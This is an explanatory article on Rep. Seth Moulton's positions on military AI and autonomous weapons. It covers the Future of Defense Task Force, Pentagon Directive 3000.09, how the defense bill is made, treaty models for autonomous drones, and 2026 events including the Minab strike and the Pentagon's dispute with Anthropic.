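# Seth Moulton on military AI and autonomous weapons

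## Who is Seth Moulton, and how can a House Armed Services member shape military AI?

Seth Moulton (born 1978) is a Democrat who has represented the 6th district of Massachusetts, which includes many of Boston's northern suburbs, in the US House of Representatives since January 2015. He sits on the House Armed Services Committee, which oversees the Defense Department and writes the House version of the annual defense bill. He argues that the Pentagon should adopt artificial intelligence faster and that the United States should lead in writing international rules for its use in war. He compares those rules to the Geneva Conventions, the treaties that protect wounded soldiers, prisoners and civilians.

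Moulton earned a physics degree from Harvard in 2001 and joined the Marines the same year. He led an infantry platoon in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, served four tours there by 2008, and left the Marines as a captain.

Two of Moulton's posts in the House bear on military AI. He and the Indiana Republican Jim Banks led the Future of Defense Task Force, a bipartisan panel of the Armed Services Committee that reported in September 2020. Since 2023 he has also been the ranking member, meaning the senior member of the minority party, on the Strategic Forces subcommittee. That subcommittee covers nuclear weapons, so it usually handles questions about AI in the systems that warn of a nuclear attack or carry a launch order. Only the chair can schedule hearings and control the subcommittee's draft of the bill, but the ranking member regularly negotiates with the chair over what goes into that draft.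 Moulton has been in the minority for eight of his twelve years in the House; Democrats held the majority only from 2019 to the start of 2023.

Moulton leaves the House in January, so the defense bill for fiscal year 2027 is the last one he can work on as a congressman. In October 2025 he announced a primary challenge to Ed Markey, the state's incumbent Democratic senator. He lost on September 1, 2026, with 35.1% of the vote to Markey's 64.9% after around 96% of the ballots had been counted (Lee, 2026, *80-Year-Old Sen. Ed Markey Holds Off Younger Challenger in Democratic Primary*). Dan Koh, a Democrat from Andover, won Moulton's House seat on November 3 against the Republican Micah Quinney Jones (Smith, 2026, *Dan Koh wins race to replace Congressman Seth Moulton*).

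### How a member's idea becomes defense law

Congress does most of its work on military AI through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy. The NDAA authorizes defense spending, but separate appropriations acts provide the money. It appeals to ordinary members because Congress has enacted one every year for more than six decades, while a stand-alone bill on autonomous weapons would most likely die in committee.

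If a member wants the Pentagon to test targeting software under battlefield conditions before troops use it, the easiest route is to get that requirement into the chair's draft, which committee staff call the chairman's mark. Early in the year, the committee holds hearings on the president's budget request, and members send the chair written requests for provisions. If the draft includes the testing rule, it needs no separate vote, and opponents need a majority to remove it.

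Each subcommittee prepares its parts of the bill. In some years the subcommittees hold their own markups, sessions where members amend a text and vote on whether to advance it. These are usually short because members leave their disputes for the full committee.

The full committee's markup is much longer, often running from the morning until late at night. It covers several hundred amendments, too many to debate individually, so staff for the two parties sort them beforehand and bundle the uncontroversial ones into en bloc packages, which the committee adopts in a single vote. Most members get most of their amendments through this way, but the text has to be mild enough that neither side objects. A rule that the Pentagon "shall test" its targeting software can easily become a rule that it "shall brief the committee" on its plans for testing. A member who refuses to soften the wording can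 still demand a debate and a recorded vote, but someone in the minority will usually lose the vote.

Then the bill goes to the Rules Committee, which decides what the full House may vote on. The majority party holds nine of the committee's thirteen seats, and the committee works closely with the Speaker. In recent years members have filed more than a thousand floor amendments to the NDAA, and the committee has allowed a few hundred. An amendment it leaves out gets no floor debate or vote, however many members support it. Many of the allowed amendments are again grouped into en bloc packages. The House then passes the bill by a simple majority.

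Meanwhile the Senate Armed Services Committee has written a bill of its own, and the two texts differ in hundreds of places. Sometimes a formal conference committee reconciles them. More often of late, the chairs and ranking members of the two committees and their staffs have done it in private talks. A provision that appears in only one chamber's bill is exposed at this point: the negotiators can keep it, drop it, or water it down into a report. Both chambers then vote on the merged text, with little or no chance to amend it, and the president signs it. (Donald Trump vetoed the act for fiscal 2021, and Congress overrode him.)

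When a member's office announces that an amendment "passed", it may mean that the committee or the House adopted it, or that it was included in the final act. The amendment becomes law only if it is in the final act.

Even in the final act, some provisions carry far more force than others. A binding provision orders or forbids something. For example, the act for fiscal 2017 required the president to establish a unified combatant command for cyber operations, and US Cyber Command is now one. A reporting requirement obliges the Pentagon to inform Congress, but not to change what it does. Under the act for fiscal 2025, the secretary of defense must send the defense committees periodic reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A statement of policy, or a "sense of Congress", records what Congress thinks should happen but cannot be enforced. The act for fiscal 2018 made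 it national policy to have at least 355 Navy ships "as soon as practicable", but in 2025 the fleet was still just under 300.

Committees also use the written reports that accompany their bills to request briefings. These requests are not legally binding, but the Pentagon mostly honors them because the same committee will write next year's bill.

The softer forms have some value. A briefing can turn up facts that justify a binding rule a year or two later, and members can quote a statement of policy at a hearing. But neither would stop the Pentagon from fielding the untested targeting software in the example above.

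### Autonomous weapons and decision support

The Pentagon defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator. The definition doesn't depend on how intelligent the system is or whether it uses AI. The Phalanx gun on US warships, which in its automatic mode detects incoming missiles and fires at them, has been in service since around 1980.

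A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has already selected. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) gives the example of "fire and forget" homing munitions. Such a missile may steer itself all the way to a target that a person chose. By contrast, when a loitering munition circles over an area, searches for enemy radars and dives on whichever one it finds, a person has chosen the area and the type of target, but the weapon selects the particular radar.

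An AI decision-support system is software that recommends targets, weapons or plans to people, who then decide. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which the contractor Palantir built for intelligence and targeting. Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made it a program of record in March 2026. Such software can combine drone video, satellite images and other intelligence, mark possible targets and propose how to strike them. As long as a person approves each strike, it does not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon.

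That boundary is under strain. *Defining Autonomy*, a June 2026 analysis by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that people still picture a drone when they hear "autonomous weapon", while the decisions that matter are moving into the software that directs the drones. It draws on the war in Ukraine, where drones now carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides. A single first-person-view drone strike there can take three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer and a commander, and each drone depends on a radio link that the enemy can jam. Armies want autonomy because it would ease both problems. Bondar and Mande say that nobody has yet fielded a drone that is autonomous from end to end, though Russia's V2U has come closest.

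Their remedy is to extend the definition to any "agent", whether munition or software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A tool like Maven would stay outside that definition as long as a person approves the strikes. Yet they also write that the directive would then cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which could include a great deal of decision-support software. The two wordings conflict in hard cases, such as when an officer approves dozens of recommendations an hour with little time to check any of them. A human is formally making every decision, so the first wording would exclude the software however poor the review.

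Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also finds that people disagree on what the term means, but wants the Pentagon to update its definitions rather than start over. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which does policy research for Congress, notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. This complicates efforts to regulate them by treaty.

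### Directive 3000.09

The American definitions come from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's internal policy on autonomy in weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012. Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, approved a revised version that took effect on January 25, 2023. That version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, including remotely operated armed platforms, but not cyber weapons.

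The 2023 text mainly requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive does not specify what level is appropriate or require a person to approve each shot. A commander who decides to release an autonomous weapon in a certain area, for a certain time and against a certain type of target may have exercised enough judgment to comply.

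Alongside that phrase, the Department of Defense text sets more concrete requirements. Developers must verify the hardware and software rigorously and test the weapon under realistic conditions. The controls must make sense to trained operators, with clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The people who authorize, direct or operate the weapons must follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. Any use of AI must be consistent with the department's AI ethical principles.

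The directive's main check is a senior review. Before an autonomous weapon enters formal development, the undersecretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it, and a similar group reviews it again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review, but not the legal review, if there is an urgent military need.

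The directive neither prohibits nor permits any specific type of weapon system, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. It only sets out when a system needs an extra layer of review before development. Many people, including some inside the Pentagon, have believed that it bans certain weapons. Under the directive as written, the United States may build a fully autonomous lethal weapon if the right officials sign off.

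Those officials work for the department that wrote the rules, and the department can change the rules without asking Congress. A change requires only the signature of the secretary or the deputy secretary. The NDAA for fiscal 2024 requires the secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, but it doesn't give them the power to block one.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The early September deadline put what NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* calls a "relatively obscure Pentagon policy document" at the center of an argument over whether the government has adequate guardrails for using AI in strikes. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote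 to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite. He asked how the department would limit the danger to American and allied troops if a new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or curtailed the judgment of commanders and operators. His leverage was limited because members of Congress do not vote on the update.

Congress has more influence when the Pentagon needs a statute. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. According to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, a new unified combatant command requires statutory authorization, so its planners have until the end of December to confer with Congress on the powers they want. Even then, Congress's influence is limited,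 because the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if no legislation is forthcoming, according to the planners' November 30 memo.

Congress could prevent the department from changing the directive's requirements on its own by writing them into law, and some members tried to in 2026. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* covers the Senate's attempt. Like any House amendment, the Senate provisions bind the Pentagon only if they are included in the final act.

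## What did the Future of Defense Task Force recommend on AI?

The first recommendation of the Future of Defense Task Force, which Moulton led with Jim Banks, was faster adoption of military AI, and the second was international rules for it. These are also Moulton's two main positions on military AI. Adam Smith, the Democrat who then chaired the House Armed Services Committee, and Mac Thornberry, its senior Republican, set up the task force in October 2019. The House Armed Services Committee (2019) asked it to review American defense assets and assess the "national security innovation base", roughly the companies, laboratories and universities that produce military technology. The task force had three months, with an option for three more.

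The other members were the Democrats Susan Davis, Chrissy Houlahan and Elissa Slotkin and the Republicans Scott DesJarlais, Paul Mitchell and Michael Waltz. The task force had four members from each party, which is unusual because the majority normally takes more seats on a House panel. Moulton told reporters at the time that too few people were asking "big-picture, long-range questions", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *House Armed Services Committee Forms Task Force to Study Future Defense Needs*.

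Over about six months, the members held two public hearings, received private briefings and traveled to Southeast Asia, Africa, Silicon Valley and Boston, and to security conferences in Halifax and Munich. At the second hearing, in February 2020, Raj Shah, a former head of the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, testified that the department spent less than $1 billion a year on "true AI research". The House Armed Services Committee's *Supercharging the Innovation Base* (2022) reports that he also urged a tenfold increase for offices like his old one, a figure the members later adopted. Another witness, Chris Brose, was chief strategy officer of Anduril, a company that sells autonomous systems to the military.

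The final report of the Future of Defense Task Force (2020) names 24 people who briefed the task force. Most were Pentagon officials, military officers, defense researchers or technology executives, including the general who ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's main AI office. Nobody on the list came from the State Department, and the only person whose listed job is close to arms control is Amy Woolf, a nuclear weapons specialist at the Congressional Research Service. This mix probably helps explain why the report's advice on buying AI is much more specific than its advice on a treaty.

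The report came out on September 29, 2020, with 11 findings and 14 recommendations, some on subjects far from AI, such as national service and the legal authority for the war on terrorism. The first finding is that China is the most significant threat to the United States over the next 20 to 30 years. The seventh warns of the economic, political and ethical consequences of losing the race in AI and biotechnology to China. The members called their report a white paper and "neither exhaustive nor conclusive". The committee's task forces cannot write legislation, so the report did not bind the Pentagon or the committee.

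### Recommendation I: win the race

The first recommendation takes the Manhattan Project as its model. It calls on the United States to "win the artificial intelligence race" by being first both to invent AI systems and to put them to use, and to set the standards for government and private users along the way. The members wrote that "cultural resistance" was holding the Pentagon back, and proposed three remedies:

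- Every major defense acquisition program would have to evaluate at least one AI or autonomous alternative before it received funding.
- Every new major program would have to be "AI-ready" and fit into the networks that the Pentagon was planning in order to link the sensors and weapons of all the services.
- The department would get broader authority to evaluate technologies that are already close to ready for use.

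The recommendation for an AI equivalent of the Manhattan Project sets no budget, deadline, or test for whether the race has been won. The original project cost about $2 billion during the war, or more than $20 billion in 2020 money. The co-chairs differed on how much money the AI effort would take. Moulton wanted far more than a single-digit percentage for AI and asked "literally" for a "Manhattan Project-scale effort", according to the recap of the launch event in Brookings' *The Future of Defense Task Force's final report* (2020). Banks said at the same event that the task was "a lot less about spending more money" and more about "forcing the Pentagon's hand", Nextgov's *Congressional Report Spotlights AI, Emerging Technologies as Future of National Security* reported.

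The rule on AI alternatives was meant to force this change. It applied to major programs, which are those that cost more than about $525 million to develop or $3.1 billion to procure, in 2020 dollars. One is the Ford-class aircraft carrier, whose first ship cost about $13 billion. At the task force's first hearing, Michèle Flournoy, a former undersecretary of defense, had asked whether the money for one carrier might do more good elsewhere. It could pay for several unmanned surveillance aircraft, more refueling and electronic warfare capacity, and long-range strike weapons.

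If the rule had applied when the Navy first sought money for the class, the Navy would have had to answer a question like hers. It would have started with the jobs it wanted the ship to do, such as sinking an enemy fleet or striking targets far inland. Then it would have designed at least one way of doing them with AI or autonomous systems, and compared that with the carrier on cost, firepower and the chance of surviving an anti-ship missile attack. The Navy could still have chosen the carrier, because the rule only required an evaluation.

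The outcome depends heavily on how the Navy frames the comparison. It designed the Ford to launch 160 aircraft sorties a day in sustained operations. If planners make that number the requirement, a force of drones and missiles would fail to meet it, however many ships it could sink. Dan Patt, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, raised this problem with the co-chairs at an event on October 30, 2020. In Clark and Patt's *Transcript* (2020) of the event, he says major programs very often "start with the old concept" and improve its performance, which leaves little room for a new one. Banks called this "a really good point" and said the rule was "just the start". He had earlier said the rule might be the report's most significant recommendation.

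The task force also did not define "AI-ready" or "AI or autonomous alternative", so it is unclear whether Flournoy's package would count as an alternative if people flew the drones by remote control. A rule that applies "prior to funding" might never cover later Ford-class carriers, because Congress has funded that program for years.

None of the three remedies deals with safety. Elsewhere in the report, the members asked for more prototyping and testing, but mainly to find out whether new ways of fighting were effective. That left safety testing of autonomous weapons to the Pentagon's own directive.

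### Lethal autonomous weapons

The report has four short paragraphs on lethal autonomous weapons. The members wrote that these weapons might reduce casualties by telling combatants from civilians more accurately, or that someone might use them indiscriminately "on a new and horrific scale". They cited no trial or combat data for either outcome. But they wrote of "the certainty" that adversaries were developing such weapons, and they wanted the United States to build strong defenses against them.

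The task force reported that about 25 countries were calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. The United States did not support one, arguing that the weapons would improve targeting and reduce civilian deaths. The members neither endorsed nor disputed that argument. They also noted that the Pentagon's standard of "appropriate" human judgment, which is still in force, is "open to broad interpretation".

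That criticism is fair, but the task force did not ask Congress to define the standard in law, or to limit autonomous weapons in any other way, in any of its 14 recommendations. The members wrote only that lawmakers must consider the moral, ethical and legal consequences.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a second official panel, was more explicit than the task force. Four months later, the commission, which Congress had created and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt led, said in a draft report that the United States should not agree to a ban on autonomous weapons. *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons* (Dastin and Dave, 2021) reports that the commission's vice chairman, Robert Work, expected such weapons to make fewer mistakes in battle than people do. The task force had drawn on the commission's earlier work and thanked Work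 in its acknowledgments, but it did not adopt his position.

### Recommendation II: a global treaty

In its second recommendation, the task force called for the United States to take the lead in drafting and ratifying "a global treaty on artificial intelligence" that would cover both civilian and military AI. It named the Geneva Conventions, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as models.

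Democracies would lead in drafting the treaty. It would establish accountability, promote collaboration and transparency, ensure fairness, limit harmful uses of AI, and include an international code of ethics and privacy protections. The parties would need to be able to amend it as the technology advanced. The task force's stated goal was for every nation to sign, "especially those that are developing and employing AI", and it said these must include China and Russia.

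Much of the treaty recommendation is about surveillance. The Future of Defense Task Force justified the treaty by citing the American commitment to human rights. In its longer explanation, the only danger it names is "the infringement of personal liberty and freedoms". The members were worried about facial recognition and China's exports of surveillance technology. The recommendation doesn't mention autonomous weapons, which the Task Force discusses separately without mentioning the treaty.

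Governments were already discussing such weapons at the United Nations, under a convention on conventional weapons. They had planned 25 days of talks for 2020 and 2021, but the pandemic cut the first year to one five-day session. A speaker describes this in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021), the transcript of a Washington think tank event. The five-day session took place in September 2020, the month the task force reported. The treaty proposal leaves open whether the United States should work through those talks or start new ones.

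The recommendation also doesn't specify which weapons the treaty would limit. If a country signed it and then fielded a loitering munition that picks out enemy radars by itself, a lawyer could not tell from the recommendation whether that broke the treaty. The three models don't settle the question, because the Geneva Conventions mostly regulate conduct, the chemical convention bans a whole class of weapon, and the nuclear treaty restricts which countries may have nuclear weapons.

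The recommendation's only reference to verification is the word "transparency". It proposes no inspections or data exchanges, though an outsider looking at a drone could not tell whether its target-selection software was switched on. One of the findings has the United States and its allies "set and enforce" the norms for new technologies, but the recommendation includes no penalty and no body to judge violations. By contrast, the task force's fifth recommendation would let a new regulator fine defense contractors that fail cybersecurity standards.

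The recommendation also gives no agency the job of negotiating the treaty. The House could have done little about that, since presidents negotiate treaties and two-thirds of the Senate must approve them. A white paper can reasonably leave the drafting to diplomats, but a treaty's success depends on those details, so the eight signatures are weak evidence that both parties would have backed an actual text.

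### Racing and setting limits at the same time

At the launch, Moulton talked mostly about a race "that right now, today, we are losing", according to Brookings. The evidence in the report is less dire. The report shows Chinese research spending rising from roughly $200 billion in 2010 to nearly $500 billion in 2017, with the United States still ahead in total. It also cites China's stated goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The spending figures show a shrinking US lead in research budgets but do not compare the two countries' military AI.

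Moulton made his fullest argument for pursuing both aims at the Hudson event. Bryan Clark, who hosted it with Patt, doubted that the Manhattan Project was the right model, since AI already existed and the problem was getting the Pentagon to use it. Moulton replied that physicists had also known about nuclear technology, but had needed to beat Germany to a usable weapon. He added a point from Ash Carter, the former defense secretary: the scientists who built the bomb then devoted their lives to making sure nobody used it. He argued that the United States therefore had to lead on "protocols and treaties" for AI, or China would set the rules.

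The history only partly supports him. Some of the scientists did campaign for international control, but Edward Teller, who had worked at Los Alamos, campaigned for the hydrogen bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima, when the United States and the Soviet Union together already had tens of thousands of warheads. If AI followed that pattern, countries would agree to limits only long after they had built the weapons.

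A better argument for doing both is that other governments are more likely to listen to a country that has the technology and offers to restrain itself. For that to work, the United States would have to name something it would give up while ahead, and the report names nothing. The treaty also needs China's signature, but the report treats China as the rival to beat and reserves the lead in drafting for democracies. China could easily see such a treaty as an attempt to lock in an American advantage.

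Racing also changes how much risk a buyer accepts. Banks said at the Hudson event that Congress should help the Pentagon to "fail fast", and the report calls for "a less-than-perfect success rate" in funding new technology. Both meant investments that don't pay off. Accepting such failures is sensible enough for prototypes but more dangerous for software that chooses targets, unless someone decides where experiment ends and fielding begins. Even Schmidt's commission, which was legally required to look for ways to "maintain a technological advantage", warned that military AI could escalate conflicts, Klare reported in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* for the Arms Control Association.

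Press coverage of the launch was mostly descriptive. FedScoop's *Lawmakers call for a 'revolution' to prepare Pentagon for the future* said the report was, for now, "mostly just a list of recommendations" and named no programs to cut. The lack of specific cuts matters for AI because both co-chairs expected to pay for new technology by retiring old weapons.

*Pentagon Is Clinging to Aging Technologies, House Panel Warns* (2020), a news article that the Office of Rep. Seth Moulton reposted, raised more doubt about the treaty. It pointed out that states held most nuclear and chemical weapons, while criminals, terrorists and teenagers can get hold of AI. This is a good objection to a treaty meant to keep people from getting AI, but a weaker one to a treaty that restricts what armies do with it, since armies answer to governments that can sign.

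The same article called it surprising that Republicans had signed on, because the Trump administration had resisted such agreements. Their support may not have been strong. At the Hudson event, Banks listed the report's four key takeaways as an AI revolution, protecting critical technology, closer work with Silicon Valley and universities, and a better-trained workforce. He never mentioned the treaty, even when Clark asked both men which policies and agreements the next administration should pursue.

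## What does Moulton mean by a Geneva Convention for AI, and could it work?

Moulton's "Geneva Convention on AI" would be an international agreement on how armies may use the technology. He uses the phrase loosely. In July 2023 he wanted big thinking on the subject, "like a Geneva convention or something", according to MassLive's *Congressman Seth Moulton concerned US falling behind other countries* (2023). He was most specific on May 30, 2023, when he told The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, which two dangers worried him most. One was AI that kills without a human, and therefore moral, decision. The other was AI programmed to ignore the long-standing rules of war, including those that limit civilian deaths.

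### An argument from self-interest

Moulton's case for a treaty rests largely on American security. Brookings' *A Conversation on Defense Policy with Rep. Seth Moulton* (2019), the transcript of a February speech, contains an early version of it. He said arms control can give a country a strategic advantage as well as make it safer. For example, if the United States and Russia scrapped similar numbers of long-range missiles, the side with the more accurate ones would gain an advantage. About four years earlier, he had called for a worldwide convention to limit the spread of drones. His reason was that the United States then led in drones, and limits might have "solidified that advantage".

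He made the fuller argument on November 22, 2022, at another Hudson Institute event. DefenseScoop's *HASC lawmaker Seth Moulton urges faster adoption* reports that he began with the Pentagon's slowness to adopt AI. He said every new weapon should have an AI component or be able to take one, and he pointed to simulated dogfights in which software had beaten human pilots. He then argued that China cares less about civilian deaths, so in a "free for all", Chinese weapons would carry fewer restraints than American ones and would probably be deadlier. He therefore saw international rules as a matter of national security as well as ethics.

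In a Boston Globe op-ed published on May 24, 2023, Moulton wrote that "AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons", a line he discussed that week with GBH, a Boston public broadcaster. He also warned that if America fell behind, someone else would set the moral guardrails. *AI vs. Nukes*, a Politico interview by Berg and Chatterjee (2023), quoted him the next day calling the situation "much more dangerous" than the early nuclear age, because he saw no comparable effort to control AI.

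Moulton overstates some of this. He told Berg and Chatterjee that the Pentagon had "no guidance" on AI and was spending half as much on it as China, as a share of its defense plans. China doesn't publish what its military spends on AI, so outsiders cannot check the comparison. But the Pentagon had adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and revised Directive 3000.09 four months before the interview. His complaint about slow adoption is stronger than his complaint about missing guidance.

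A deadlier weapon is also not always more useful. An army hunting a missile launcher gains nothing from a drone that hits passing trucks too. Restraint is a real disadvantage when the launcher sits beside an apartment block and the American commander holds fire where a Chinese one might not, but this happens less often than Moulton implies.

### Against a pause, and perhaps against a ban

In March 2023 more than a thousand researchers, executives and others signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Moulton disagreed with such calls. On Fox News Radio's *Extra* that June, he said the United States should press ahead with AI on the battlefield to keep an edge over its adversaries and to limit civilian casualties. He told GBH that the government would never catch up with all the technology, and that slowing it would delay cures for cancer.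 He therefore wanted Congress to regulate only the most extreme risks, such as AI in warfare and disinformation.

He offered little evidence that autonomous weapons would spare civilians. A separate op-ed in The Boston Globe argued that they might protect civilians better than soldiers do, provided the two worked together. This is plausible, since a machine has no life to protect and can wait for a better look before it fires. But it would have to tell fighters without uniforms from civilians, which trained soldiers also get wrong.

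The example Moulton gave GBH was the Patriot air defense system, which finds its own targets but needs a person to press the button. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot computers mistook a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 for missiles, and the batteries shot down both jets, killing three airmen. The crew that hit the Tornado approved the shot based on what the screen showed.

It is less clear what Moulton thinks of a ban. Taken literally, the first concern he gave The Cipher Brief would rule out any weapon that decides by itself whom to kill, which is roughly what campaigners for a ban want. But he told GBH that the trouble starts when robots are "not properly programed" to follow the rules of war. He imagined Vladimir Putin receiving a robot that spares civilians until someone turns off a switch, and then kills everything in its path. A ban would forbid Russia to have that robot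 at all, while a rule about conduct would allow the robot but forbid turning off the switch. Moulton didn't say in these interviews which he wanted.

### Three treaties and one drone

The three models named in the task force's treaty recommendation would apply very differently to the same weapon. Suppose an army owns 10,000 small armed drones, and an operator picks each one's target on a screen. The manufacturer then sends out a software update that doesn't change how the drones look but lets them search a square kilometer and attack anyone carrying a rifle, without the operator's approval.

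The **Geneva Conventions** regulate conduct and protect people. Under this model, the army could install the update. A commander who launched the drones over a town would have to expect them to hit fighters and spare civilians, and would be held responsible if that expectation was reckless. Nobody would need to inspect the drones in advance. The weakness is that if a drone struck a market, investigators would need to know whether the operator or the software chose the target, and only the attacking army would have the logs.

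Moulton's choice of name is also awkward. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 mostly protect people in enemy hands. The detailed rules on choosing targets and limiting collateral damage are in a 1977 addition, Protocol I. Unlike China and Russia, the United States has not ratified it, although it accepts many of its rules as customary law.

The **Chemical Weapons Convention** bans a whole class of weapon, and inspectors check that countries have destroyed their stocks. A similar ban would make the software update itself illegal. But an inspector at the depot would see ordinary drones, and the army could delete the software before the visit and reload it afterward. The convention is still a good model for wording the ban, because it prohibits toxic chemicals according to their purpose. Chlorine is legal for treating water and illegal as a weapon. A drone treaty could similarly allow target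 recognition that alerts an operator and forbid using it to fire, though inspectors would still have no stock of banned weapons to count.

The **Non-Proliferation Treaty** gives countries unequal duties. Five recognized nuclear powers promise to work toward disarmament, while the other members give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. On this model, a few countries could install the update and the rest could not. Ukraine would be very unlikely to accept being one of the rest, since it is using the technology to survive. Enforcement would also be difficult. Nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium, which are hard to make and hide, but software costs almost nothing to copy. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in July 2023, the policy analyst Klon Kitchen called the open release of AI models "instant proliferation". Alexandr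 Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, replied to similar worries that military AI needs military data, which is harder to get. But a treaty would have trouble tracking data too.

Stanford FSI's *Today's AI Threat* objects more broadly that comparing AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack is misleadingly simple. The bigger problem for a treaty is that AI has no equivalent of uranium.

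The best of Moulton's precedents is the fourth, which he gave to The Cipher Brief. A 1995 protocol bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. It has no inspectors, yet China, Russia and the United States have all joined, and armies don't use the weapons. But armies gave up very little, because they can still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. They will be much more reluctant to give up drones that choose their own targets, because these can keep attacking after the enemy jams their radio links.

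Of the three official models, Geneva's suits drones best because it can work without anyone seeing the code, but it mostly operates after people have died.

### Would anyone obey it?

Moulton argues that a treaty is worth having even if some countries cheat. He told Fox News in spring 2023 that countries have violated the Geneva Conventions, "but they've helped a lot". This is a good argument if the aim is to protect civilians, since fewer die even if only half the world's armies obey. It works less well for his strategic argument, because if the United States keeps the rules and China secretly breaks them, the treaty widens the gap he fears.

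He has a better reply that he doesn't spell out. He assumes that the United States will restrain its weapons with or without a treaty. If so, a treaty that matches existing American limits would place no new restrictions on the country, and any Chinese compliance would be a gain. But such a treaty could be no stricter than American policy, which does not require a person to approve each shot, so it would probably permit the drone update.

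China also has to want a convention. Moulton pointed out to Berg and Chatterjee that Washington and Moscow reached many nuclear agreements during the Cold War. More recently, in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* describes as "only the starting point". Both countries would suffer from a nuclear war that a computer started by mistake, so each has a reason to comply. Drones pose a smaller shared danger and offer a larger military benefit. A Chinese negotiator could also quote Moulton's 2019 remark about solidifying an American advantage.

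The lack of an agreed definition is a more manageable problem. Moulton told Berg and Chatterjee that the question is "what a killer robot looks like", since autonomous drones more or less existed already while a robot infantryman was five or ten years away. Negotiators could avoid much of this problem by regulating what a weapon may attack, where and for how long. Such rules would allow a ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles but prohibit the updated drone, which hunts people.

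The argument that the law of war already covers Moulton's concerns is right about the second one. Anyone who programs a robot to kill everything in its path is planning an illegal attack, and Putin's switch would be illegal under present law. A treaty limited to that concern would mostly restate existing rules. Addressing his first concern would add more, because existing law doesn't clearly require a person to make each decision to kill.

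Moulton's views on the Pentagon create another difficulty. He was wary of a House bill that would have put military AI under more central direction, and he told The Cipher Brief that he was privately urging service chiefs to "get ahead of the Pentagon". This approach may well speed up adoption, but a government that promises other countries its drones will follow certain rules needs to know what software each service has installed.

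### Iran, Anthropic and the meaning of "lawful"

These questions arose in practice during the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). On the first day of the war, a strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. The New York Times reported that a preliminary US investigation had found the United States responsible and blamed outdated targeting data.

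Moulton was one of about 120 House Democrats who wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on March 12. In the letter, led by Jacobs, Ansari and Crow (2026), they asked whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, and whether a person had verified it. They wanted answers by March 20 and urged the department to publish its investigation's findings. A treaty that relied on strike records would need armies to publish such findings routinely, even when they were embarrassing.

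Former military officials blamed people for the Minab strike, pointing to stale data that humans had curated and fed into Maven, according to Military Times. If they are right, neither of the dangers Moulton listed in 2023 describes what happened, because a person could have made the decision using software that nobody had programmed to ignore the law. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. A treaty that could prevent another Minab would need rules on how recent target data must be and how much time a reviewer gets, which Moulton's two concerns don't cover.

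The Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic directly concerned autonomous weapons. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the department gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on February 27 to drop its objections to using its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. A Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in either and wanted AI for "all lawful purposes". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that on the day of the deadline President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth then directed his department to label the company a supply-chain risk.

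No American law bans autonomous weapons, so "all lawful purposes" includes them. If the United States had joined a treaty requiring a human decision to kill, the phrase would have excluded them, and the limit would not have depended on one supplier's contract. The department would probably resist such a rule. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, came to see Anthropic's restrictions as an "irrational obstacle", according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He said the military was working on procedures that would allow more or less autonomy depending on the risk.

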